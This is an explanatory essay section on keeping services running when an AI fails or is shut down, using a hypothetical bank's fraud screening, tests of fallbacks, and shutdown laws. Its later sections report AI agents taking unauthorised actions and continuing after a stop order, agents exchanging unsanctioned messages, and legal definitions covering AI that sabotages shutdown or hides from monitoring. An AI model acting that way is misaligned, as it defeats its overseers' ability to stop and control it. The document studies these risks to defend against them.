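An AI can also fail without stopping. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a limit on downtime misses this kind of failure. A model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, perhaps because customers have changed or the developer has updated the model. The usual monitoring would still show the service as healthy. Shelby calls this *silent degradation* and wants firms to set a limit on errors and decide in advance when a worsening model counts as failed.

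Suppose thieves try to steal $100,000 from the bank's customers on an ordinary day and the AI stops 90 percent of it, so customers lose $10,000. If new kinds of fraud gradually reduce the AI's success rate to 60 percent, customers lose $40,000 a day. After 50 days at that level, the extra losses total $1.5 million, the same as in the half-hour outage, even though the screening never went down.

The argument is sound, but Shelby overstates how badly existing rules fit the problem. The PRA says that a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and expects firms to test for this. The FCA requires firms' tests to consider the corruption or manipulation of critical data. DORA's definition of a critical function covers "defective" performance as well as interruption, and the law calls for tests in which quality falls to an unacceptable level. A bank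 whose AI screening missed 40 percent of frauds could not safely tell its supervisors that it had stayed within its impact tolerance just because the AI kept answering.

Under the rules, however, the bank decides what counts as unacceptable. The rules require a time for every service but no error rate, so Shelby's practical proposal still adds something. The paper supports the proposal with reasoning and three invented examples, but no tests or data from firms. It claims that AI makes partial failure the normal case but does not measure how often this happens. It also claims, plausibly but without figures, that the teams responsible for AI and for resilience rarely share a register of what the firm depends on.

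In an example very close to this bank's case, Shelby describes a firm that replaces the fixed rules that monitor its transactions with a machine-learning model, then gets rid of the rules. Shelby calls the model *irreducible*, meaning that the service has no workable fallback without it. Keeping the rules up to date would make the dependency *degradable*, because the service could continue in a reduced form. Shelby also says that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". By that standard, the bank's fallback isn't a control until the 12 extra reviewers have their training and access.

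To apply an error limit, the bank must know how often the AI is wrong, but customers may not report a theft for days or weeks. Shelby suggests using test cases with known answers. The bank could mix invented frauds into the transfers it sends to the AI, and make sure those test transfers move no money. Suppose an AI that is working properly catches 90 percent of the invented frauds, and the bank raises an alarm when the AI misses 15 percent or more.

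Larger batches cause fewer false alarms. With 100 test frauds every eight minutes, a healthy AI would miss at least 15 by chance about 7 percent of the time, causing about 13 false alarms a day. With batches of 400, it would miss at least 60 only about 0.1 percent of the time, causing a false alarm roughly once every five days. If the AI's true success rate had fallen to 80 percent, a batch of 400 would reveal the drop more than 99 percent of the time.

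These calculations assume that the test frauds resemble real ones. Old examples will not reveal whether the AI misses a new trick, and an intruder who learned to recognise the tests could let the AI catch them while it missed real frauds. The bank should therefore keep changing the tests and also watch customers' reports, even though those arrive late. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is harder when a model runs on somebody else's servers and can change without notice. Test frauds help here because the bank needs to see only the model's answers.

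### Does the plan fit within 30 minutes?

The interruption is timed from when the screening falls below its minimum service level, so it includes the time before anyone notices. The batch of test frauds takes up to eight minutes to reveal a fault. Arranging a call among three managers and reaching a decision takes ten minutes. Switching the transfers to the fixed rules takes four, and the extra reviewers need fifteen more to log in and bring the screening back to its minimum service level.

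| Step | First draft | With the decision authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect the fault** | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| **Decide to shut the AI down** | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| **Switch to the fixed rules** | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| **Reach the minimum service level** | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Total** | **37 minutes** | **29 minutes** |

The first draft exceeds the limit by seven minutes, even though none of its steps looks slow. Faster computers would not solve this, because switching takes only four minutes. The bank saves more time by letting the fraud manager on duty make the switch alone when one of the listed triggers occurs, after taking two minutes to confirm that the trigger is real. For this to work, the board has to accept that the manager will sometimes shut down a sound system, and must not punish a reasonable mistake. Otherwise the manager will probably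 phone somebody first, which would add back the ten minutes.

A plan that takes 29 minutes leaves almost no margin under the 30-minute limit. If the actual time is normally distributed around 29 minutes with a standard deviation of three, it will exceed the limit about 37 percent of the time. The bank can save six minutes by calling the extra reviewers as soon as the alarm sounds, so that they log in while the manager confirms the trigger and staff make the switch. The expected total is then 23 minutes, and with the same variation it exceeds the limit only about 1 percent of the time. Reviewers would answer a needless call roughly every five days, which is a small burden compared with a needless shutdown. The bank will need timed exercises to check its estimates.

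Some compromises will exceed the 30-minute limit whatever the bank does. For example, an intruder might let selected thefts through for three weeks before the security team found out. The specification should therefore include a second limit that starts at discovery. Since the 30 minutes include 8 for detection, the bank could promise to restore the minimum service level within about 20 minutes of a confirmed trigger. It would still have to record the three weeks as a failure, because otherwise it would have little reason to discover faults sooner.

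### Writing down the harm on both sides

The bank lists triggers without saying why each one justifies a shutdown. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) offer a way to work out the reasons in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI systems from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. They ask an organisation to identify scenarios in which it would have to shut an AI down wholly or partly. For each scenario, it should document how the shutdown would affect people, work processes and the organisation itself, including extra time and cost, and compare this with the damage from leaving the AI on. It should also record who would carry out the shutdown, how and with what priority, and how to make up for the lost service.

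For the bank, this comparison can give very different results for the same trigger. Suppose a day on the fallback costs $50,000 more than usual in reviewers' wages and compensation for delayed customers. If an intruder has disabled the screening, thieves could take that much in a minute, so the bank should switch at once. If the AI has slowly got worse at spotting ordinary fraud and now stops 60 percent of it, switching to rules that stop 80 percent would save customers only $20,000 a day. The bank might do better keeping the AI and adding a few rules for the frauds it misses.

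The manager has two minutes and cannot tell which scenario it is, because both begin with a failed batch of tests. So the bank should switch first and investigate later. If the cause turns out to be ordinary decline, the bank can bring the AI back with extra rules alongside it until the developer has improved it. The European Union's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024), part of DORA's technical standards, allows for this by requiring a plan to state the conditions for starting and ending the response, and any exceptions.

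Poretschkin and colleagues also want the organisation to check which other processes use the function it may shut down. The bank might find that its AI's fraud scores also help decide who can open an account online. A shutdown would then stall online account applications too, and the same reviewers could not take on the extra work. The bank would need to add these applications to the specification or let new customers wait.

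An assessor will find it much easier to check that the bank has written such a comparison than to check that its figures are right. The required comparison also leaves out how likely the possible damage is, so the bank still needs the shutdown threshold. Even rough figures are useful, however, because a duty manager who sees that a mistaken shutdown costs about as much as one minute of theft may act faster.

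### When can the AI come back?

A time limit can pressure staff to restore a system too early. If the reviewers are having trouble logging in and 28 minutes have passed, somebody may suggest turning the AI back on to stay within the limit. UK rules do not require this. The PRA says that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot trust the underlying data, and that an impact tolerance should not force a firm into an inappropriate action. The FCA advises that a firm should generally not stay within its limit if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. The bank should put the same exception in its specification, where the manager on duty will see it.

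Before the AI returns, the bank needs evidence that it has removed the cause of the fault. Passing a batch of test frauds shows only that the AI catches those frauds today, and an intruder may still have access. The bank should be able to name the cause, identify the change that removed it, and recreate the conditions that led to the fault without the fault recurring. This may take an hour if a faulty update was responsible, but if nobody can explain the fault, the bank may have to stay on the fallback for much longer. It should therefore decide in advance how many days the reviewers can keep going. When firms restore backup data on their own systems, DORA requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the source system, which reduces the chance of restoring the problem along with the data.

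Someone other than the manager responsible for the delayed transfers should approve the return. That manager will be hearing from angry customers and may accept weak evidence.

The AI can then return in stages. At first it screens transfers without the power to hold or release them, and staff compare its decisions with those of the rules and reviewers. Next it decides 5 percent of transfers, then 25 percent, then all of them. The first of these live stages should last long enough to reveal a rare fault. If a remaining fault affected one transfer in 10,000, the AI would have to handle about 30,000 transfers for a 95 percent chance that the fault appears at least once. When the bank is busiest, this takes ten hours at 5 percent of traffic, which is 3,000 transfers an hour, and two hours at 25 percent.

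Reviewers also need to check a good share of the AI's decisions during these hours, so that somebody recognises the fault when it occurs. The bank should keep the fallback staffed until the last stage is over. Stages give much less protection against an intruder, who can wait until they are over, so the bank still has to know the cause. The FCA accepts that a firm may resume a degraded service before fixing everything, but usually only if this is better for clients and markets than waiting for a full repair.

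The last condition is that the bank checks the work done while the AI was off. DORA requires firms to keep accessible records of activity before and during a disruption, and to carry out checks and reconciliations when they recover. If the bank used the fallback for three hours at its busiest rate, 144,000 small transfers went out without any screening and the rules handled another 36,000. The restored AI can examine all 180,000. If it flags its usual 0.2 percent, 12 reviewers can look at the 360 cases in three hours. Some of the money will be gone, but the bank can warn customers before a thief returns to the same account. After a compromise, this check should go back to the earliest time the intruder could have had access.

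The bank also has to reconcile its records with what customers did. A customer whose transfer was waiting may have paid the bill from another bank, so releasing the waiting transfer would pay it twice. The bank should ask customers before it releases old transfers. It should also copy the reviewers' decisions into the AI's data, or the AI may hold a payment to a payee a reviewer approved an hour earlier.

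*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which discusses how to stop agents during tests, warns that an AI that can act as well as advise may already have scheduled an action or started a program that keeps running without it. For example, if the bank's AI had arranged to unfreeze an account at five o'clock, the account could still be unfrozen while the fallback was running. Finding and cancelling such instructions depends on records that the AI cannot alter, like the payment agent's checkpoints. The bank should cancel the instructions at shutdown and check for any it missed before restoring the AI, which might otherwise repeat them.

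After the return, the bank can replace its estimates with what happened. DORA requires a review after a major incident of, among other things, how promptly staff responded to alerts and how well they escalated the problem. If the manager took six minutes to decide instead of two, the bank should find out why before it specifies two minutes again in the next version.

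## How can a fallback be tested before it is needed?

The bank expects its fixed rules and 24 reviewers to take over fraud screening in about 23 minutes, but that figure is a sum of guesses until the bank switches the AI off. It could test the fallback by talking through a shutdown in a meeting, or by switching the AI off without warning on a Friday afternoon. More realistic tests find more faults but also put more customers at risk.

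### From a meeting to a full switch-over

In a *discussion exercise*, often called a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a shutdown talk through a hypothetical one. They might discover that two managers each think the other makes the decision, or that the developer's emergency number is stored on the system they would be switching off. The exercise takes an afternoon and harms nobody. But people only describe what they believe would happen, so they don't find out, for example, whether the reviewers' passwords still work.

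The bank can also run the fallback in parallel, sending the rules a copy of every transfer while the AI continues to make the decisions. This measures the rules' speed and accuracy at full volume without affecting customers. However, the test can miss a dependency on the AI's systems because the AI is still on. If the rules look up payees in a database on the AI's server, they will work during the test but fail when the bank disconnects that server.

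In a planned partial switch-over, the fallback makes real decisions about some of the traffic. By switching 5 percent of transfers to the fallback, the bank learns whether the switch works and how customers react when the rules hold a payment. It learns little about review capacity, because even at the busiest time the rules would wrongly hold only about 12 of these transfers an hour, enough work for little more than one reviewer.

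An unannounced switch-over of all traffic at peak load also tests whether the 12 reviewers from other departments stop their other work and log in. The bank could run its tests on a schedule like this one, using the standards in its specification as pass criteria.

| Test | How often | Pass criterion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discussion exercise** | Every three months | Everyone names the same decision-maker, and no step relies on the AI's own systems | Anything that people wrongly believe works |
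| **Parallel running** | One day a week | The rules screen 200 riskier transfers a minute, catch 80% of test frauds and would wrongly hold at most 2% of honest transfers | Hidden dependence on the AI, and faults in the switch |
| **Planned switch-over of 5%** | Monthly | The same accuracy, with the switch complete in four minutes | Too few reviewers, or reviewers who are not expecting the call |
| **Unannounced full switch-over at peak** | Twice a year | Minimum service level within 30 minutes, then held for three hours | Problems that take days to develop, and most effects of a compromise |

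The bank should start with the cheap tests, since customers shouldn't have to discover a fault that a meeting could have found.

### Hospital generators

For decades, hospitals have tested the emergency generators they fall back on when mains power fails. Fluegeman and Tan's *How to Avoid Generator Failure in Hospitals* describes three ways these generators fail: the engine doesn't start, it starts but the switchgear doesn't connect it, or it carries the load for a while and then fails. An AI fallback can fail in all three ways too.

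The Joint Commission's *Generator* (2016), guidance from a body that accredits US health-care organisations, requires a monthly test of at least 30 minutes at no less than 30 percent of the generator's rated capacity. Staff must begin by cutting the normal supply or simulating its loss. The test is invalid if they let the generator run before transferring the load, because in an emergency the generator has to start from cold and supply power within ten seconds. The bank would make the same mistake if it warned its reviewers to log in before a test that was meant to be unannounced.

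A hospital whose backup generator cannot reach 30 percent load in monthly tests must run a longer test each year, with half an hour at 50 percent load and an hour at 75 percent, according to Health Facilities Management's *Complying with inspection, testing and maintenance for electrical systems*. Every hospital must also run a four-hour test every three years.

Failure rates for generators show why the longer tests matter. Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, combined several sets of records to help US military bases plan their backup power. They calculated the probability that a generator is still supplying power after $t$ hours as

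$$R(t) = A\,(1-f)\,e^{-t/m},$$

where $A$ is the probability that it is in service when the outage begins, $f$ the probability that it fails to start, and $m$ the average running time before a failure. The table applies their formula to two sets of generators of similar size.

| | Well maintained | Poorly maintained |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails to start** | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| **Average running time before failure** | 1,662 hours | 61 hours |
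| **Works for 30 minutes** | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| **Works for 12 hours** | 99% | 81% |
| **Works for two weeks** | 82% | Under 1% |

A poorly maintained generator has about a 73 percent chance of passing all 12 half-hour tests in a year, yet it would fail in almost one in five 12-hour outages. Generators at US nuclear plants, which are mostly much larger, failed to start or to carry the load 0.66 percent of the time. The figure of 0.13 percent is rough because Marqusee and colleagues counted 44 failures but knew the number of attempted starts for only 35 of the 239 generators, and assumed that attempts were as frequent for the others. The poorly maintained generators were all in Hong Kong, so maintenance may not explain the whole difference.

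These rates do not apply to AI fallbacks, but short tests can miss problems in them too. A half-hour test cannot show whether reviewers become careless on the third day, or how well the rules work when the payment histories they rely on are a week old. An AI fallback also changes more between tests than a generator does, because the bank keeps updating its rules and software.

### Restarting a dead grid

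Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so grid operators designate some, called *blackstart* units, that can start without it. Fully testing a plan to restart a regional grid would require blacking out the region, so operators test parts of the plan.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, makes generators pass several physical tests before it awards them a black start contract, and can test them unannounced afterwards, according to ERCOT's *Black Start Resources* (2025). Each unit must start without help from the grid once a year, according to FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by US energy regulators. Every three years it must energise a power line and show that it can supply customers' demand steadily, and every five years it must start the largest motor of the next power station in the plan. The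 study recommends voluntary tests that go further, though these may be inadvisable if they mean cutting off households.

Even units with this kind of testing can fail together. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) that more than 150 blackstart units had outages during a severe winter storm in December 2022. They failed in ordinary operation, not while restarting a dead grid, and the study gives no failure rate. But 119 burned natural gas, and the cold affected many at once. Tests in mild weather would not have revealed this common-cause failure. NERC recommends testing in extreme cold where possible and accepts discussion exercises where it isn't.

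About half of the units in NERC's survey could run on a second fuel, but only a few owners had tried starting on it. In the Texas study, one unit could not start on oil without first starting on gas. Another needed electricity from a utility to start, though it could draw on more than one grid. NERC also found that owners mostly contacted their fuel suppliers by landline, email and other web services, some of which could fail in the same blackout.

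An owner can find such faults by removing everything the fallback is supposed to work without. During a test, the bank would stop sending transfers to the AI's servers and also disconnect those servers and the developer's network. This is far easier than blacking out a region to test a power grid, because the bank can reconnect them within minutes.

### Breaking things on purpose

Large software companies deliberately cause failures in their live systems, a practice they call *fault injection* or chaos engineering. Around 2010, Netflix began using Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Netflix later added exercises that move all traffic out of a cloud region. Frequent small failures give engineers a reason to build services that survive them, because a fragile service soon causes trouble for its own team.

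Google has held company-wide disaster tests since 2006. It breaks live systems and bars some leaders and experts from helping, to find out whether anyone else can do their work. The bank should run a test in which its head of fraud can't help, because a plan that works only when the most experienced manager is on duty is likely to fail at night.

Google also uses planned outages to expose dependence on a service. Its internal service Chubby, which helps programs coordinate, failed so rarely that other teams began building systems that could not work without it. Google's engineers set a target for Chubby's availability, and if the service exceeds it in a given quarter, they deliberately take it down. Teams then discover their dependence during a short outage that the engineers can end. An operator could do the same with an AI that rarely fails, before staff and suppliers arrange their work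 around it.

Facebook's outage of October 2021 shows the limits of these exercises. During maintenance, a faulty command disconnected the company's data centres from each other and from the internet, and its services were down for about six hours. Facebook had often practised losing a data centre or a region, but never the network connecting all of them. The outage also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate it. The company said its earlier exercises helped it restore services without overloading them. Practising for one failure can therefore help with another, but mainly where the two overlap.

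These companies publish examples and methods but usually not the share of tests their systems fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate like the one for generators. Their approach also suits services with many interchangeable servers, where losing one of a thousand is a small fault. The bank, however, has only one fraud-screening AI.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose the bank switches over once a month and passes all 12 tests in a year. If the fallback fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure probability still compatible with the results, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

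$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 12 passes in a row, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but a fallback that fails more than one time in five could still pass every monthly test for a year. To bring the bound below 5 percent, the bank needs 59 passes in a row, which takes almost five years of monthly tests or just over a year of weekly ones. If it allows for one failure, it needs 93 tests. Getting below 1 percent takes 299 passes in a row.

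Monthly tests alone would take about 190 years to show that a single generator fails to start no more than 0.13 percent of the time. Researchers could estimate such a low rate only by combining records from many generators. Banks that use the same fallback could combine their results too, but the combined results would be misleading if one bank had fewer reviewers or different rules.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble a real emergency. Suppose the fallback works 99 percent of the time on quiet Sunday mornings but only 60 percent of the time on Friday afternoons. The bank would have a 55 percent chance of passing 59 Sunday tests in a row, but it would learn almost nothing about Fridays from them. Repeated tests with the same reviewers, at the same hour and with the same test frauds also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

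Changes to the fallback make earlier test results less informative. If the bank rewrites its rules after six months, only the last six of its 12 passes tested the new rules, and six passes are consistent with a failure probability as high as 39 percent. Some earlier evidence will still be useful, such as whether reviewers answer their phones, but the bank should repeat its full switch-over after any large change.

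The bank can collect evidence faster by testing some parts separately. It could automatically send a few invented transfers through the switch every night and reach 299 tests within ten months. It could then save the expensive full tests for what the small ones cannot measure, such as whether everything works together under load.

### A compromised AI is harder to test than an absent one

The tests so far use an AI that has not been compromised and that stops when staff shut it down. Passing 59 of them could show that faults in the fallback itself cause it to fail less than 5 percent of the time, but not how often whatever compromised the AI would also compromise the fallback.

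A compromised AI may keep giving plausible answers. To test whether staff would notice, the bank could put a small program between the AI and the payment system to change the AI's decision from "hold" to "release" for some test frauds. The people watching the system should not know when this will happen. They pass if they notice within the eight minutes set in the specification and the duty manager then switches to the fallback.

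The bank should also try a narrower fault, such as releasing every payment to 20 particular accounts. General test frauds would probably miss it, so the bank would need people to recheck a random sample of the transfers the AI released. If they check 1 percent and thieves send 50 payments, the chance that at least one is in the sample is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 percent. Checking even 1 percent of the riskier transfers would need 12 more reviewers at the busiest time, doubling the normal team. The bank may decide this is too expensive, but it would at least learn from the test how long such a theft could continue.

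A compromised AI can also corrupt data that the fallback uses. In a separate copy of the system, testers could mark 1,000 strangers as past payees, let the nightly backup run, and then start the rules. If the rules treat the strangers as past payees, the corruption has reached the fallback. The bank should then try to restore an older, clean copy. For an intrusion that lasted three weeks, it needs a copy more than 21 days old, and anyone customers first paid after that copy was made will look new. If this raises the number of riskier transfers from 200 to 260 a minute, the bank needs 32 reviewers instead of 24. A test that only checked whether the backup file opened would not reveal the shortage.

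To test whether a compromise of the AI could spread to the fallback, the bank can give security testers the same passwords, keys and network connections as the AI and ask them to change the fallback's rules or stop the rules from running. The bank passes only if the testers fail and their attempts raise an alarm. This test is stricter than reviewing the network diagram, which may omit a recently added connection.

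The AI may also keep acting after staff believe they have stopped it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on defence, describes a hypothetical logistics system that acknowledges an order to stop while another agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The article recommends using independent records to confirm a shutdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" to check that an agent has lost access to every system and stopped all activity.

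The bank could schedule the AI to unfreeze a dummy account an hour after shutdown, then check whether it stays frozen. The bank should also try each of the AI's keys to confirm they no longer work. Homeland Security News Wire recommends testing agents together, because the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July tests were meant to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

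None of these tests covers every compromise, because testers choose faults they can think of and an intruder may think of others. Passing them therefore gives much weaker assurance than 59 passed tests for a generator's ordinary faults.

### When the test causes the accident

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its backup power. If the plant lost outside electricity, its diesel generators would need about a minute to reach full power. Engineers wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could power some of the cooling pumps during that minute. Earlier tests had failed, and the engineers planned another for 25 April, while shutting the reactor down for maintenance.

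That afternoon, a grid controller in Kyiv asked the plant to keep generating. This delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift with little time to prepare. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the reactor's power fell to about 30, and the operators could raise it to only about 200. This type of reactor was unstable at such low power, and the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods to keep it going. They had also blocked a signal that would have shut it down when the turbine stopped, so that they could repeat the test if necessary.

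The operators went ahead with the test anyway. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite sections at the ends of the control rods briefly increased the reaction in part of the core, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of radiation sickness over the next few months.

The first official account mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency gave more weight to the reactor's design and the failure to warn the operators properly about it. Better discipline that night might have prevented the explosion, but the shutdown system would still have been dangerous.

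An AI operator can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand when to stop a test. The bank might stop if a real attack is under way, if the trained staff have gone home, or if fewer than 20 reviewers have logged in after 20 minutes. Whoever runs the test needs the authority to stop it without embarrassment, and should not disable a safeguard to keep it going. Stopping the test means switching back to the AI, so staff should first rehearse switching back at low volume.

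The bank's test is much safer than Chernobyl's in one respect, because the AI still works properly and can take over again within minutes. It can also score transfers in the background during the test, so a small safety team can stop thefts the rules would miss. If a day on the fallback costs $50,000 in wages and compensation and lets thieves take another $10,000, a three-hour test costs about $7,500, or more at peak. Two tests a year would cost far less than the $1.5 million that thieves could take in half an hour without screening. Fifty-nine would cost over $440,000, so the bank may reasonably accept weaker evidence from a few full tests and many small ones.

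A failed test would do more harm at the hypothetical hospital. The hospital could switch off its alarm screening for an hour and keep extra nurses nearby, who would step in only if an urgent alarm went unanswered. Each time they stepped in would count as a failure of the fallback. The extra nurses would make the test safer for patients, but the nurses on shift might behave differently if they knew help was close. If the hospital cannot find enough extra nurses for even one hour, it already has strong evidence that it could not manage an unplanned shutdown.

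### What AI companies have rehearsed

The US government held its first discussion exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information and working together, but the account gives no findings.

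In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which an AI disrupts banking, communications, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises. None of the developers appears to have published what it learned. No one appears to have published results from 2025 or 2026 for an exercise that switched off an AI people depended on and measured how well the fallback worked.

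Real incidents provide some evidence about stopping an AI. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review, the institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers.

OpenAI's incident of 20 September went less well because the automatic stop failed. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, so a drill that tested only the alert would have passed. OpenAI needed to test the alert and the stop together, and have somebody independently check that the run had ended. Neither incident tested a fallback, because nobody outside either organisation depended on the runs.

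## Who can order a shutdown, and who must keep the service running?

Lawmakers have given much more thought to stopping a dangerous AI than to keeping its users' services running. Several American and British proposals would let officials order a shutdown, but none had become law by late November 2026. The clearest requirement for a tested fallback was in a Montana bill, and legislators removed it before passing the rest.

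An operator's duty to keep an essential service running comes mostly from older rules for its industry, such as the UK and EU rules that hold a bank responsible when a supplier fails. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires organisations in energy, transport, health care and other sectors to plan for business continuity, including backups and crisis management. These rules apply to the loss of an AI system as they do to any other failure.

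### What Montana removed and California reconsidered

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects people's right to own and use computers, but one section deals with AI that controls critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the operator would have had to consider the disruption it might cause. The operator would also have needed a plan for running the facility without the AI, including a fallback, and would have had to test that plan and review it at least once a year. The draft set no minimum service level or time limit, but it covered much of what the hypothetical bank put in its specification.

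The governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The enacted version requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The operator can write the policy after it has started using the AI, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A power company could therefore comply without finding out whether its staff can run the plant with the AI off.

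The Act may also make it harder for Montana to order a shutdown. Any state restriction on the lawful use of computers must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The draft's example of such an interest was being able to shut down an AI that runs infrastructure and return control to people. The final text's example is only that the operator develops a policy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a court could still accept an emergency shutdown, but the state would have to justify it.

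California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, required developers of the most expensive models to have the capability, before training began, to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the model and any copies under their control. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It did not have to provide a substitute, and a developer that does not know which hospitals use its model could hardly estimate the disruption. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all criticised the bill.

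Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He had a point about shutdown, since a hospital can depend on a small, cheap model. But the bill was also meant to prevent catastrophes, and the most capable models are a sensible place to start for that purpose.

Two years later, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Newsom revived the idea. On 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Their November report proposes letting officials halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). A halt order would take effect at once,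 though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger passed.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to act. Large developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The hypothetical hospital may benefit most from the rule about the least restrictive measure, because officials would have to consider blocking one abusive account before withdrawing a model from everyone. However, the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists no duty to give operators notice or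 a backup. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and legislators could not introduce new bills before 7 December.

### A stop button in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to "a halt in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 15 requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows, but does not require, developers to achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

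Article 14 at least accounts for the danger of stopping. But on the hypothetical ward, a safe state means that a nurse still responds to every life-threatening alarm. The developer cannot build that into its software, because it doesn't employ the nurses.

The operator also has duties under Article 26. If it has reason to think that a high-risk system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the developer and the authorities. The article makes no express exception for cases where stopping is more dangerous than continuing. A hospital with too few nurses to handle the unscreened alarms might have to choose between breaking this rule and putting patients at greater risk. A court would probably be sympathetic, but the hospital would be safer with a fallback that let it obey the rule.

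The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The EU also deliberately left fraud detection off the Act's high-risk list, and Montana's definition of critical AI excludes antifraud software. The hypothetical bank's screening would probably fall outside both laws, even though half an hour without it could cost customers $1.5 million. Lawmakers may have seen fraud detection only as a protection and overlooked the harm of losing it.

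### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned their provider at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would need to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

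The bill lists several milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving dependent services to "a backup system or an earlier version". But when DHS wrote the detailed rules, it would only have to *consider* requiring developers to be capable of these. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it could still decide to require no backup. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, claims that the Act would "establish a graduated response framework", but the text doesn't guarantee one.

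DHS could issue an order once it determined that a covered incident had occurred. These incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". DHS would have to weigh the harm from continuing, $H$, but not the harm from stopping, $S$, because its duty to consider critical infrastructure applies only when it writes the rules. Congress could fix this by requiring DHS to weigh $S$ for each order as well.

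After a shutdown order, the developer must preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators and allow the model to be restored later. The developer must also notify operators "to the extent practicable" and tell them how the order may affect them. The bill sets no minimum notice, so staff on a hospital ward might not hear about the order until their screening stopped.

A developer has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider a shutdown order, and DHS has five days to answer. If DHS does not answer, the request fails. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first review ended, while the ward can tolerate only ten minutes. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives the hospital no right to challenge the order, although the hospital may know much more about the harm. The bill also sets no expiry date for an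 order.

The maximum penalty for disobeying an emergency order is $20 million a day. A developer that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would make more each day by leaving it on than it would pay in fines. The government could also sue, and few large companies would openly defy an order. But the fine may do little to discourage a developer from acting slowly or disputing what the order requires.

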